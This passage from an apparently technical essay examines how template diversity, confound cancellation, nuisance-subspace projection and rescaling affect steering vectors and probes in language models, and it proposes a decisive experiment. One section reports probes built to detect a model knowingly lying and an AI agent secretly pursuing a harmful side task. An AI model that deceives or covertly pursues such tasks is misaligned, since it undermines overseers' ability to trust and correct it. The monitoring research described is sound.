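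One can detect a compromise by splitting the templates into two halves and computing a direction for each topic within each half. If cosines between the halves are much higher for the same topic than for different topics, the direction changes with the topic. Both comparisons should be between halves, because template effects shared by all topics would raise the cosine between different topics within a half. Robertson and colleagues' concept granularity is a related measure, but its comparisons between different questions include pairs with the same template.

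Adding templates can't close the gap between a direction averaged over topics and the direction for each topic. If the directions that different topics converge to have an average cosine of $g$ with each other, their mean has a cosine of about $\sqrt{g}$ with each of them. For $g = 0.25$, that is 0.5, so even a mean estimated without error is about 60 degrees from the direction for a typical topic.

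The wanted direction may exist, at least for truthfulness. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained linear probes on different kinds of truth and lying in Llama 3.3 70B. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own kind, but one trained on an unusual kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on a different group of truth datasets. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. This shows that one direction can fit them all, but because the training data covered every kind in the test, it doesn't show that a direction built from some kinds would work on the rest. A mean difference could also miss a direction that a trained probe finds.

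*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used three much broader kinds of template: hypothetical descriptions of a character, dialogues and narration. The researchers computed a steering vector for "evil" from each kind and a fourth from all three together. They tested each vector on all three kinds and had a language model grade how evil the output was. The table gives the increase in the grade.

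| Vector built from | Tested on description | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 | +9.9 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 | +12.2 |
| All three | +9.0 | +20.1 | +8.3 | +12.4 |

Pooling the forms gave the most even results but didn't improve the average over the best single form. The pooled vector's weakest result (+8.3) was better than the weakest result of every other vector. These differences are small compared with the variation between single answers, where the change had a standard deviation of roughly 20 to 35 points. Still, they suggest that the main benefit of diversity may be fewer bad results on unfamiliar wording, which an average score can hide.

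### Choosing templates to oppose a confound

Two well-chosen templates can sometimes cancel a confound that dozens of random ones would only dilute. If one template has the effect $+u$ and another has $-u$, the two effects cancel in the average. Balancing the answer letters A and B across pairs works the same way.

Marks and Tegmark used this idea for truth directions in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They added negated statements to statements about cities, and "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones. Both additions improved accuracy on other datasets. Much of the improvement from the negated city statements was on other negated statements, where a template containing "not" would be expected to help. The improvement from the "smaller than" statements is more interesting because it extended to datasets with a very different structure. Marks and Tegmark suggest that opposite statements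 offset features other than truth. Adding opposites only works for confounds that someone has thought of and knows how to reverse.

### Removing nuisance directions

Instead of waiting for unwanted effects to cancel, we can estimate where they lie and remove them. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, do this with data on other concepts, which they call nuisance classes. Their method has four steps:

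1. Collect activations for the target concept and for each nuisance class, and compute the mean of every class.
2. Subtract the average of all the class means from the target's mean. The result, $\delta$, plays the role of the mean difference.
3. For each class, compute a scatter matrix $S$, which records how far its activations lie from the overall average in each direction. Then form $S_{\text{target}} - w\,\bar S_{\text{nuisance}}$, where $\bar S_{\text{nuisance}}$ is the average over the nuisance classes and $w$ is a chosen weight.
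4. Keep the leading eigenvectors of this matrix (often 32 of them) and project $\delta$ onto the space they span.

The projection keeps only the parts of $\delta$ along which the target's activations vary more than those of the other classes.

Xenos and colleagues tested whether the projection removes a confound by planting one. They sorted the instructions for ten concepts into five topic groups and built a dataset with about 90% of its examples from one group. Without the projection, the direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. With the projection, the cosine was 0.071 and the score was 0.543. Deleting the planted direction by hand gave a score of 0.583, so the projection recovered most of the loss without any topic labels.

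The method also beat six other steering methods on four benchmarks in each of three models. On AxBench, which covers many open-ended concepts, it scored 0.36 to 0.47 points higher than the ordinary mean difference. Much of this gain seems to come from the projection, since adding it to the ordinary mean difference raised scores by 0.28 to 0.36 points. The researchers tuned the settings for each concept, but with one fixed setting the method still did best in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Telling the model to include the concept worked better than the method on AxBench but worse on the other three benchmarks.

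Xenos and colleagues also varied the number of nuisance concepts from 0 to 50, using 20 target concepts and five random draws for each number above zero. Adding 5 to 10 gave most of the benefit. The score was 0.811 with 10, peaked at 0.814 with 20, and fell with 50. They suggest that a large pool brings in noise or concepts that overlap with the target.

The pattern in these numbers suggests that a few varied comparison classes are enough to locate the main nuisance directions. The numbers don't translate into template counts, because a nuisance concept isn't the same thing as a wording. The method can also only remove nuisances that the other classes reveal. If an odd instruction format occurs only in the target's data, the other classes don't vary along it, and the projection will tend to keep it.

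In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a sparse autoencoder to clean up the activations before averaging them. They amplify the features that best separate positive from negative examples, then rebuild the activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the steering success rate of the mean difference on all six concepts they tried, by between 2 and 16 percentage points. Each test had 50 prompts, so the smallest gain is a single prompt. They also searched over many settings, which may account for some of the smaller gains.

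This method addresses noise but not shared confounds. If the positive texts are always longer, a length feature separates them from the negative texts very well, and the method would amplify it.

Another option is to look for parts of the model that respond to the concept in the same way across formats. Opiełka and colleagues scored each attention head by whether its outputs were more similar for prompts about the same concept, regardless of format, then summed the outputs of the highest-scoring few. The resulting vector from multiple-choice prompts raised "sweet" by 35 percentage points on the "salty" prompt, where the function vector had mostly raised the bracket. It steered somewhat less strongly when the formats matched, with a gain of 49 points instead of 56. This approach still requires several formats, but it uses them to choose heads rather than to cancel out format effects.

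A simpler fix is to rescale every difference vector to length 1 before averaging. In a raw average, longer vectors count for more, which reduces the effective number of templates. If one of five templates produces vectors ten times as long as the others, the average has about as much template error as an average over 1.9 equally weighted templates. Robertson and colleagues found that rescaling improved steering for 12 of their 20 concepts in Gemma 3 27B and never made it worse by more than one point out of 100. The largest gain was 6.5 points for the Golden Gate Bridge obsession, where a few samples had vectors about ten times as long as the rest. Rescaling didn't reliably help in the other two models, whose vectors varied less in length.

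### Diversity with a fixed amount of data

Adding templates usually adds pairs too, so a fair test has to hold the number of pairs fixed. No published experiment seems to do this for mean-difference directions.

The closest experiment is in *Telling FIBS*, where Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when a model knowingly says something false. Their dataset contains 163,016 conversations in 28 families, each with a different topic area or type of conversation. They fixed the number of training conversations at 3,000, 6,000, 15,000 or 39,000 and varied the number of families from 1 to 28, wherever the families were large enough. They repeated each setting with ten random orderings of the families. They tested how well the probes detected an AI agent secretly working on a harmful side task.

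At a fixed amount of data, more families helped only a little. Of 108 comparisons between two family counts, 16 showed a gain whose 95% interval was above zero, and one showed a loss. Chance would produce about three such gains. Fifteen of the 16 gains were at 6,000 conversations, and nine of those were gains of 0.016 to 0.049 in AUROC over a single family. The number of families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015 with 15,000 conversations and 0.005 with 39,000. At 3,000, the orderings varied too much to tell whether more families helped. More conversations did improve every type of probe.

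This doesn't show that a single template is nearly enough. Many of the families already contain varied conversations and a large set of follow-up questions, so even one family can include many wordings. The test also leaves less for diverse training data to fix. After each of the agent's actions, Hollinsworth and colleagues append a question about its behaviour and take the difference between the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No", which cancels any effect of context that shifts both scores equally.

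Earlier results for mean-difference directions showed more benefit from diversity. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built directions that separate correct from incorrect answers in Llama 2 7B Chat. On eight datasets from other tasks, a direction built from the TruthfulQA dataset alone averaged 50.7% accuracy, close to guessing, while one built from 41 datasets averaged 70.5%. Accuracy generally rose as they added training tasks, up to all 14.

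The number of examples rose with the number of tasks, but that probably didn't cause the gain. Liu and colleagues found that 10 examples per dataset did about as well as 800, and 10 from each of 41 datasets is only 410 in total, about half of what they allowed from a single dataset. But each dataset had its own topics and kinds of error as well as its own template, so the gain can't be attributed to wording alone. Liu and colleagues also classified answers with a fixed cutoff, without subtracting between "Yes" and "No", so shifts caused by the context could do more harm than in Hollinsworth and colleagues' test.

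Fine-tuning provides a loose analogy. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (2024) describes a study in which training on more kinds of task, with the same number of examples, improved results on new tasks. The benefit of varying the wording is less clear. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reports that training on several phrasings of each instruction raised average performance but didn't reliably make results on individual examples less sensitive to phrasing.

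### An experiment that would decide the matter

A direct test could compute each direction from 480 pairs, well above the hundred or so at which steering levelled off in Hao and colleagues' experiments. Each pair would have its own topic, and only the number of templates would change, from 1 to 5, 20 and 60, so that the topics contribute the same error each time.

For each number of templates, the researchers would randomly draw two sets with no template or topic in common, build a direction from each, and repeat this many times. If the template effects are independent, we can predict the cosine between the two directions. The next table uses the variance components derived from Robertson and colleagues' grids and assumes a noise ratio of 10, as before.

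| Templates per direction | Topics per template | Predicted cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 96 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 24 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 8 | 0.95 |

The number of pairs shouldn't be much smaller than this, or sampling noise could hide the differences between templates, as it did in the smallest samples of Braun and colleagues.

The researchers would also test every direction on new topics, using about 20 templates that other people wrote in formats the original templates don't include. They would scale all vectors to the same length, measure AUROC and steering, and report results for the worst template as well as the average. They would need to repeat this for several concepts, including a concrete one like the Golden Gate Bridge and an abstract one like honesty.

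If the scores on the outside templates keep rising as the number of original templates grows from 5 to 60, wording diversity matters much more than researchers currently assume. If the scores level off at five templates, well below the score of a direction built from the outside templates themselves, the original templates probably share a confound, and writing more of the same kind won't help. If even the direction built from the outside templates does well on some topics and badly on others, the researchers should compare directions between topics before writing more templates.
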